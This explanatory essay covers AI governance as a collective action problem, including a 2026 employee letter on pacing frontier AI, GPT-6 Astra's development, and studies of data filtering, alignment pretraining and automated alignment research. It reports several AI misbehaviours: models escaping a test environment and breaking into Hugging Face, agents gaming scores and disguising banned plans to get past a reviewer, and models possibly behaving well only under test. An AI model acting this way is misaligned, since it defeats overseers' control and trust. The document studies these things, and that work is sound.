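# AI governance as a collective action problem, and whether human decisions can steer frontier AI

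## Who makes the decisions behind a frontier AI model

AI governance is the set of public and private rules, institutions and agreements that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that train them, known as frontier developers. People in this debate often argue that how these systems turn out depends on human decisions about design, testing, release and pace. They often add that no company or country can easily act on this alone because whoever holds back may lose ground to rivals, which would make AI governance a collective action problem.

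On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers issued a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that AI could make the future dramatically better, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". They say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and society may need the option to buy time. But they say every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

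The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those technical and governance tools. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Their request depends on both claims. There would be no point in gaining time if the outcome were already fixed, and a company that could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage would not need the government's help.

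The count was 1,134 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,273 two days later (Le360, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development*). The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It has 867 named and 267 anonymous people, of whom 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The names include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

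OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' open letter, so it was not a staff revolt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Andrew Trask compared the signatures with LinkedIn headcounts and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, in a rough tally reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The list is good evidence of what senior researchers at these companies will say in public, but weak evidence of what the median employee thinks.

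Several signatories doubt that pacing would work. In the comments that akrolsmir preserved, Danny Sawyer of Google expects any attempt to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful; he signed because he would rather have a researched plan than an improvised one in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, calls deliberate pacing heavy-handed and thinks it may never be necessary. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not be "expansive or excessive". His colleague Joseph Krisciunas calls his own endorsement conflicted, as he is firmly against regulatory capture (the bending of rules to suit the companies they bind). David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, is instead frightened by every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and he is not confident that the world can negotiate one in time. The signatories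 agree that the option should exist, but they disagree widely about whether to use it and whether it would work.

### From computing budget to withdrawal

A frontier model results from a sequence of decisions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published so much about it.

The first decision is the computing budget. Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic of training) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Executives and the investors who pay for data centres decide on a commitment of that size, and they have to do so before they know what the model will be able to do. Investors also have a large financial stake in any later decision about slowing down. In July, Axios put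 the share of the stock market tied to the AI narrative at roughly 40%.

Staff then choose the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI's choices included filtering the web pages its crawler had collected, using conversations from ChatGPT and Codex (its coding tool) where users' settings allowed it, having older models such as GPT-5.6 write synthetic examples, and working with experienced professionals to produce samples of office work. Governments already have some influence at this stage, since the summary follows a format set by the European Union. The format covers where the data came from, copyright and illegal content, but not what the model should be able to do.

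The training objective is harder to see from outside. After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. In practice the grader's scores are the objective, and careless grading rewards cheating as readily as honest work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits "more careful and consistent grading" with part of Astra's better behaviour. According to Axios, OpenAI also told reporters that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. This matters for the first of the two claims because people at OpenAI decided to delegate that supervision, but each such delegation leaves fewer of the later choices to people.

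OpenAI adds safeguards on top of what the model has learned. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests, stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task midway. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitor covers all external use in which Astra operates tools, at "significant compute cost". Chips that run a monitor cannot serve customers or train the next model, so executives have to decide how much computing power to allocate to this technical safeguard.

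Then come the tests, and with them the question of what counts as passing. OpenAI judges its models against its own Preparedness Framework. Under that framework a model is at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a user gives it only a high-level goal.

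OpenAI decided that Astra met this bar, the first of its models to do so. Outside organisations, including SecureBio for biology and Irregular for cybersecurity, took part in the testing, but OpenAI wrote the threshold and made the decision. The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show most clearly how much depends on the judgment of a small group of people. One test asks the model to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set the warning line at a score of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. That line may well be sensible, though OpenAI admits that setting one is difficult. Astra's best score was 0.40.

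Companies use models internally before releasing them, and events in the summer of 2026 showed that this use requires separate decisions. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not among them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that one was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release and later deactivated and encrypted. A rule that took effect only at release would not have applied to that prototype. OpenAI then stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions until 28 August. It also began requiring Astra models to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model keeps to its authorised task, before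 staff could use them.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got it first, paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were to follow within days, and OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Formally, a company's board has authority over its executives in such decisions. In May 2024 OpenAI created a committee of directors, at first including Altman, to advise the full board on critical safety decisions, as ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* reported at the time. Altman left it that September, when OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee with the authority to delay a release. The US government has lately held models back as well. Nolan describes a two-month period in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service for several weeks to comply with export controls.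 In the same period, officials judged GPT-5.6 to be similarly capable, and OpenAI had to postpone its general release and offer it in tiers with limited access. These cases leave no doubt that officials have the power to hold models back, though they can be criticised for using it with few published rules.

A developer's decision whether to publish a model's weights determines whether it can enforce any later decision about the model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or retrain it. OpenAI sells access to Astra but keeps the weights, so it can tighten a safeguard overnight or switch the model off. A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up this control because it cannot recall the copies. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could go offline only because Anthropic had kept their weights.

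### How few companies are involved

Few people make these decisions. Trask's LinkedIn figures, as reported by thezvi, give about 10,500 employees for OpenAI, 10,200 for Google DeepMind and 5,600 for Anthropic. Most of these roughly 26,000 people have no say over a training run or a release. Four employers account for 98% of the first day's signatures on the July statement, although that partly reflects whom the organisers set out to reach. Other companies are involved too. Employees of Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines also signed, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. Staff of Elon Musk's xAI, another frontier developer, were conspicuously absent. US developers and policymakers fear that Chinese companies, which publish the weights of many of their models, are catching up.

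The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the processors that frontier developers train on, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to make them. A government that wanted to limit large training runs would need to deal with only a few firms, and a site with 100,000 GPUs is hard to hide. Controlling chips would do much less to limit the use of a model whose weights are already public, since running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

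### Properties, uses and speed

The decisions in Astra's history concern the model's properties, its uses and the speed of the whole field. Data, objective and safeguards shape the properties, which include what the model can do, what it refuses and how well people can monitor it. Access rules and account checks shape its uses. A single developer can change the properties or the uses on its own authority, as OpenAI did in August. The speed of the field is harder for one developer to control. OpenAI held up its own work for weeks, and Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week OpenAI released Astra. There is no sign that these rivals waited, though one week of launches does not prove that they gained from the delay. The second claim, that nobody can easily act alone, is mainly about speed and is weaker when applied to properties and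 uses.

The vocabulary is also most confusing when it concerns speed. A pause stops a defined activity for a time. OpenAI's two weeks without certain training runs were a pause, and an inspector with access to the data centre could in principle have confirmed it. Pacing means continuing development but slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It is a milder demand but probably harder to specify, because the parties would need a shared measure of capability and an agreed rate of growth. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta who signed the July statement, wrote that the phrase still needs "much more clarity". Song wants any scheme to be based on measured risk, since arbitrary thresholds could hold back useful work and still miss the danger.

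Tying a pause to test results is an older idea. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes linking pauses to evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and draws on a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A ban goes further than either. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The people behind the July statement mostly want neither a pause nor a ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

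Some politicians have since asked for more than the employees did. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, and to keep working together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities. The lawmakers appealed to the companies directly instead of waiting for the federal government to act. Judging when the arrangement could end would require a way to measure both kinds of progress that rivals would accept, which Deason and Song found missing.

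## Whether the course of a technology is open to choice

OpenAI's staff made many decisions about GPT-6 Astra, but those decisions may not have mattered much. If a rival would have built a very similar system a few months later, the decisions determined little beyond whose product came first. Steering a technology means making decisions that change whether it arrives, when it arrives, whether it comes before or after other technologies, or what properties it has. Long before frontier models existed, historians and philosophers were debating how far anyone can steer technology.

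### The argument for steering

The fullest recent case that people can steer AI comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalls that when he entered the field in the 2010s, some people imagined building AI as a roll of the dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this was a mistake. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The probability of disaster from AI is not fixed.
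2. It varies with how people build, test and release AI systems.
3. Identifiable people control those steps.
4. So those people can change the outcome.

He gives two examples to support the claim that the risk varies. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards the developer installs and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what happens inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He grants that the risk will never be zero, but thinks the right choices can make it very small.

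That last claim is stronger than his premises support. A risk that people can lower from 60% to 40% depends on their choices but is still enormous. Experiments on existing models can show that choices change the risk, but nobody can yet run them on the much stronger systems that worry people most.

The conclusion also requires a developer to control more than its own model. Anthropic decides how to train Claude, but it has no say in how xAI trains Grok, and the public is exposed to both. Amodei answers that good practices spread because rivals copy whatever helps Anthropic recruit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that AI does not happen to us and that "choices made by people determine its future". But it is referring to the choices of societies and governments, and it also says that the risks depend on the rate of progress and on global coordination, which no developer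 controls.

People who agree that AI's future is open can still disagree about who should decide it. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about that future is inevitable, since regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. He concludes that governments should set the rules, and that letting Amodei or his competitors design their own oversight would be a mistake.

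### A fixed order of invention

The opposing view, usually called technological determinism, covers two claims that could be true or false separately. One is that inventions arrive in a fixed order whatever anyone decides, and the other is that a society's machines largely settle how its members live. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) divides the strong form of the social claim into two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all patterns of social life, and that technical change is the single most important source of social change. Winner notes that few thinkers accept both outright. Nobody has isolated the effects of technology from those of climate, religion, markets and other possible causes.

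The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, defends a moderate version of both claims. He thinks the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill because technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue". His evidence is that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that big leaps are rare (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can predict in general terms what will be possible decades ahead. He attributes this pattern to two constraints, which are that engineers cannot build what nobody yet understands or what industry lacks the skill to make. For example, James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder, and there could be no steam industry until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

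Heilbroner did not think this amounted to proof, and some of his concessions support the opposing view. Manufacturers in France and then England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system took root only in America, mainly because the government supported it and labour was expensive. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine well over a thousand years before anyone used steam to run a mill. So even if the order of invention is fixed, the gap between two steps can be very long, and it depends partly on what a society rewards. Slowing AI down by a year or two would not require changing that order.

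His conclusion is also about a particular period of history. He argues that technology seems to run by itself in societies where markets have set technical change loose and the means of controlling it are still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until there was far more public control of technology than in 1967. On this account, the premise that identifiable people control the important steps may be mostly false today, but people could make it true.

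Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote *The future of AI is already written* for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone now chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers can delay the stream but not stop it.

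People who argue that the course of a technology is not open to choice have good examples of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

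Parallel invention is strong evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, but much weaker evidence that a society has no choice. The Aztecs had "roughly the same technologies" as the Spanish only in a very loose sense, since Cortés arrived with steel, guns and ocean-going ships, none of which the Aztecs had. The similarities are also in broad capabilities, whereas the risk from AI depends heavily on details. Hall and Héroult found the same process, but that is no evidence of how safe either man's smelter was. Such details can be decided for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because of the power industry's influence over consumers decades ago.

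Barnett and colleagues also discuss two apparent counterexamples. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but coal and gas were available as substitutes. Countries have held back from human cloning, but cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Their answers are reasonable, but they narrow the claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Even for those technologies, Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. Because pacing requires only delay, this concession removes most of the argument against it.

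Two replies challenge the essay's reasoning. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that it leaves no room for humanity to become better coordinated than it is now. A civilisation that could act on shared intentions could choose its path through the possible technologies. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, thinks the essay's philosophy is an excuse for people who want to build the technology anyway. The essay does end with a job advertisement, but a self-serving argument can still be right, so Kulveit's objection is more useful.

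### How competition could fix the outcome

Competition best explains how the outcome could be fixed even if every decision along the way is free. Suppose ten states could adopt a new weapon and eight of them refuse. If the weapon is decisive, the two adopters will conquer the others or frighten them into copying it, and eventually every surviving state will have it, even though most states initially refused it. Similarly, companies that reject a decisive technology go bankrupt or imitate their rivals. Barnett and colleagues rely on this mechanism when they predict that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind.

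Someone who argues this way can accept that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that each developer controls how it builds. But they deny that a careful choice will last if it puts a developer at a disadvantage to rivals who do not make it. This argument is stronger where competition is fiercer. Where rivals are few, far behind or bound by an agreement, such a choice can survive for a long time. Competition also removes only choices that affect a developer's chance of winning. A safeguard that uses 1% of a company's computing power might survive a race that would quickly eliminate one that uses half.

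In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) proposes a version of inevitability that applies only in the long run. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that neglecting a line of research only delays the result, because general progress in instruments and understanding keeps making the neglected work easier, until a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false, because some capability might always remain too difficult, or people might be able to develop one and never do so.

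The conjecture includes no dates, and it is compatible with all the premises of the steering argument. Bostrom writes that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and institutions, and on what people choose, and that having a capability does not mean using it. If the conjecture is true, people cannot permanently prevent a capability from being developed while research continues. Restraint would also get harder over time, because defeating it would take fewer and fewer resources.

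### Who is in control

Winner challenges the premise that identifiable people control the important steps. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he suggests asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?", because a technological society may impose requirements on whoever holds office. His best illustration is Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. The machines made roundups faster, as the herders wanted, but the herders also gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals tame, and the reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford the machines and had to leave herding. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal, though none of the herders had chosen this when they took up the snowmobile.

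Winner also describes a "technological imperative", meaning that anyone who chooses a technology has to supply everything it needs to work. People who wanted cars also needed roads, fuel and repair shops. Frontier developers may be in a similar position. Once a company commits to an enormous data centre, it needs revenue to pay for it, and that need will affect every later decision about whether to delay a release. The executives who make those decisions are identifiable people, but they decide under pressures that they or their predecessors created years earlier.

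Winner does not think people are helpless, however. He calls the usual pattern a voluntary determinism, in which people accept drift because they expect most of the surprises to be pleasant. He points out that city governments could have foreseen the rise in urban noise and limited it, but did not. In later work he compares this drift to sleepwalking and says belief in technological determinism is one of its causes. If people drift because they do not look ahead, looking ahead should give them some control, though the herders could hardly have predicted all that happened to them.

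### If we do not build it, someone else will

People often argue that AI is inevitable by saying that if we do not build it, someone else will. Philosophers would call this a replaceability argument. It is true only if another developer has the chips, staff and knowledge, wants to go ahead, and would not be deterred by seeing the first developer stop. This is plausible for any single frontier developer today, but much less plausible for all of them together. If every company in the United States and China that can assemble a hundred thousand advanced chips stopped, it would be hard to name another developer that could replace them.

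The risk also depends on whether a second builder replaces the first or joins it. Suppose each of two projects has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 10% if one replaces the other, and 19% if both go ahead.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, gives a simple example of when the argument justifies rushing. In it, your country and another could each build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the resulting world order. If the other country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise that country leads. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the two. Rushing is justified if the other country is certain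 to rush, since it lowers the risk of extinction and gives you a world you prefer. But if the other country is not going to rush, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

The case for waiting is strong if the rival waits. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 1, extinction 0, and a world led by the rival *v*. Rushing is worth 0.5. If the order that follows from waiting is worth the average of 1 and *v*, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, which is more than 0.5 whenever *v* is above 1/9. Rushing therefore makes sense only if you think a world led by the rival is almost worthless. These probabilities are invented, and the case for rushing against a rival who rushes depends on believing that your own project is the safer one, which both sides are likely to believe about themselves.

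If the claim is true, a company that builds frontier AI can fairly say that AI would have been built without it. But that does not excuse the company for leaving out safeguards that its replacement would have included, or for bringing the technology forward by a year. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or wait for others to start it. They want to hasten it because they expect abundance and medical cures, and if they are right about the cures, more people would die if it were delayed. But urging people to hasten automation only makes sense if they can change when it happens, even if they can't prevent it.

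Carlsmith also gives reasons to drop out of the race even when others will continue. A company might think it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it otherwise. It might want to slightly reduce the pressure on others, or to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. It could also keep publishing safety research, with more resources free for that work. He acknowledges that everyone would still be exposed to risk from the developers that stayed in.

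### Getting the protection first

Even if dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner or later, people may still be able to develop protections first. According to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom proposed this idea, called differential technological development, as a principle for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Policy would aim to change the order in which capabilities arrive by speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. With engineered viruses, that might mean having good detectors and fast vaccines before the tools for making new pathogens become cheap. With AI, it might mean learning to read a model's internal workings before letting AI systems design their successors. Amodei's proposal for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would take over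 that design work, fits this pattern.

Heilbroner's constraints limit how far people can choose the order in which technologies are developed. Nobody could have developed tools for inspecting large language models before such models existed, so people can choose the order only where neither technology is a prerequisite for the other. Some work also advances both safety and capability. Careful grading of the kind OpenAI used for Astra makes a model more useful, so a company that funds it as safety research also gets a stronger product.

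Barnett and colleagues would object that competition will undo any chosen order of development. Developers might agree to build only tools that assist workers, but a robot that cleans a room alone can be copied a thousand times, whereas a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it. They are probably right that nobody can refuse a much cheaper alternative forever. Drago nevertheless thinks differential development is achievable, and it doesn't require refusing forever, only a long enough lead for the protective technology to be working when the dangerous one arrives.

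### The Collingridge dilemma

Planning such a lead means deciding what is dangerous before anyone has seen it in use. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

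Winner had made a similar point a few years earlier. Democratic politics relies on people organising to defend their interests, but the people a new technology will harm often do not know it until the harm has happened. By then they can ask for little more than compensation. He observes that children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists treated its effects on them as a serious question.

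The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than a hundred independent experts, describes a present-day counterpart, the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This adds a risk to acting early, since a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology. Rapid progress makes both mistakes more likely because it shortens the time between the first clear evidence of a problem and widespread dependence on the system that causes it.

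The usual way to soften the dilemma is to keep decisions reversible, as OpenAI did when it released Astra in stages without releasing the weights. Carlsmith similarly argues for "building the brakes", or creating the ability to restrain AI development before there is proof that anyone will need it. People can support this while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, as the signatories of the July statement did. They would still eventually have to agree on when to restrain development, and the evidence may be no clearer by then.

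### Whether careful work is enough for stronger systems

Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the steering argument from the opposite direction to the determinists. He agrees that developers can make the risks much worse by doing their jobs badly, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects to Amodei's confidence that good operations and moderate caution will also be enough on the way to superintelligence. He finds no explanation of why Anthropic could build such a system safely, or why, if it could not, Amodei would realise this and stop.

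The objection is serious because care works today partly by letting people learn from mistakes, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. A much more capable system might recognise its tests and behave well only while they lasted, or it might do irreversible damage before anyone could respond. In either case, nobody would get a second attempt. A developer could follow every procedure correctly and still fail, because it designed them for systems that its staff could understand and outmanoeuvre.

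Amodei could reply that the choices he has in mind go beyond running the present process well. He wants legislation that requires companies to host outside evaluators, limits the speed of AI self-improvement and controls the pace of frontier development. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If careful operation will not be enough for stronger systems, the decision whether to keep building them matters even more, so the risk still depends on human choices.

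This is a good defence of the claim that choices change the risk, but it does not show that they can make the risk very small, which would require evidence about systems that do not yet exist. His promise to stop is also less reassuring given his view that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. If careful operation failed and Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would carry on, and the risk would depend mainly on their decisions, which Anthropic does not control.

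## How far different design, testing and release decisions change a model's risks

Amodei's second premise, that the risk varies with how people build, test and release AI, is the easiest part of his argument to check on existing models. Researchers can train two models that differ in a single decision and compare them. They compare things that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how well a model answers questions about dangerous pathogens or how often it selects a deceptive option, because they cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe this way.

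### Choosing what a model reads

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), one of the cleanest comparisons, tests whether leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training text keeps the model ignorant of it even when someone later tries to teach it. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). The baseline model got ordinary web text. For the strictest filtered version, they dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. They reused some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

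The researchers tested the models on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what someone building a weapon would need. Models could score well on the standard test without knowing the biology, since always picking the longest of four answers scored 46%. So the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

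The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo safeguards that a developer adds after training, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. This resistance is most useful for models with published weights.

Running 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training text. The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might supply. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, blocked this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the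 model and supplied the passages, so filtering makes misuse harder without preventing it.

It takes less than 1% of the computing power used in training, so developers could keep doing it even while racing each other. But a developer that sells to biologists might not want its model to know less biology.

Filtering training data seems to work less well on a model's tendencies than on its knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic text without getting lasting protection. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge.

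Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied tendencies directly. They trained four models of the same size, varying only the text about AI, and gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. One action was what a developer would want, and the other was misaligned but useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown. Two of the models got extra synthetic documents, about 1% of their training text, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 scenarios, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

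| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. All four models then received the same further training, of the kind companies use to make a model helpful and safe. After this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The drawback was a drop of at most four percentage points in average performance on seven tests of general ability.

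It is harder to explain why, after the further training, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target later. Whatever the reason, a developer could not have predicted the finished model's behaviour from the earlier stage alone. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through hours of work with real tools.

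Both experiments used models far smaller than GPT-6 Astra. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which the 100,000 GPUs used for Astra could in principle supply in twelve minutes. No company is likely to repeat its largest training run just to vary one decision, so evidence from controlled experiments on the full training of frontier models will probably remain scarce.

### Training away known failures

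A developer can also try to fix a finished model's failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, checked the score and tried again.

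The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, on a test where 1 is perfect, closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined three to five tests per failure by taking the geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero, so an agent could not make up for neglecting one test by doing very well on another. The rules also barred agents from using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

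For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the failure in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked on only one test per failure, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison was unfair to the humans, who each had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The results do suggest that effort can reduce these failures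 and that this effort is getting cheaper, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 for a researcher.

The same study partly addresses the concern about model size with a test on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But here Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the Petri score. Although the small models matter less, their results are more trustworthy because those experiments used Petri only as an independent check.

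The experiment also changes what human control of the process means. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference, but people still chose the ten failures and the tests, and agents have no target to work towards if nobody has thought to measure a failure. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research is too vague to score this way. They worry that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. A developer could then release a dangerous model while sincerely believing it was safe.

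Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in a few it disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. They note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for systems that try harder.

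### What testing changes

Tests reduce risk only if somebody acts on what they reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic provide some good examples in their work with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both companies take part voluntarily, according to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

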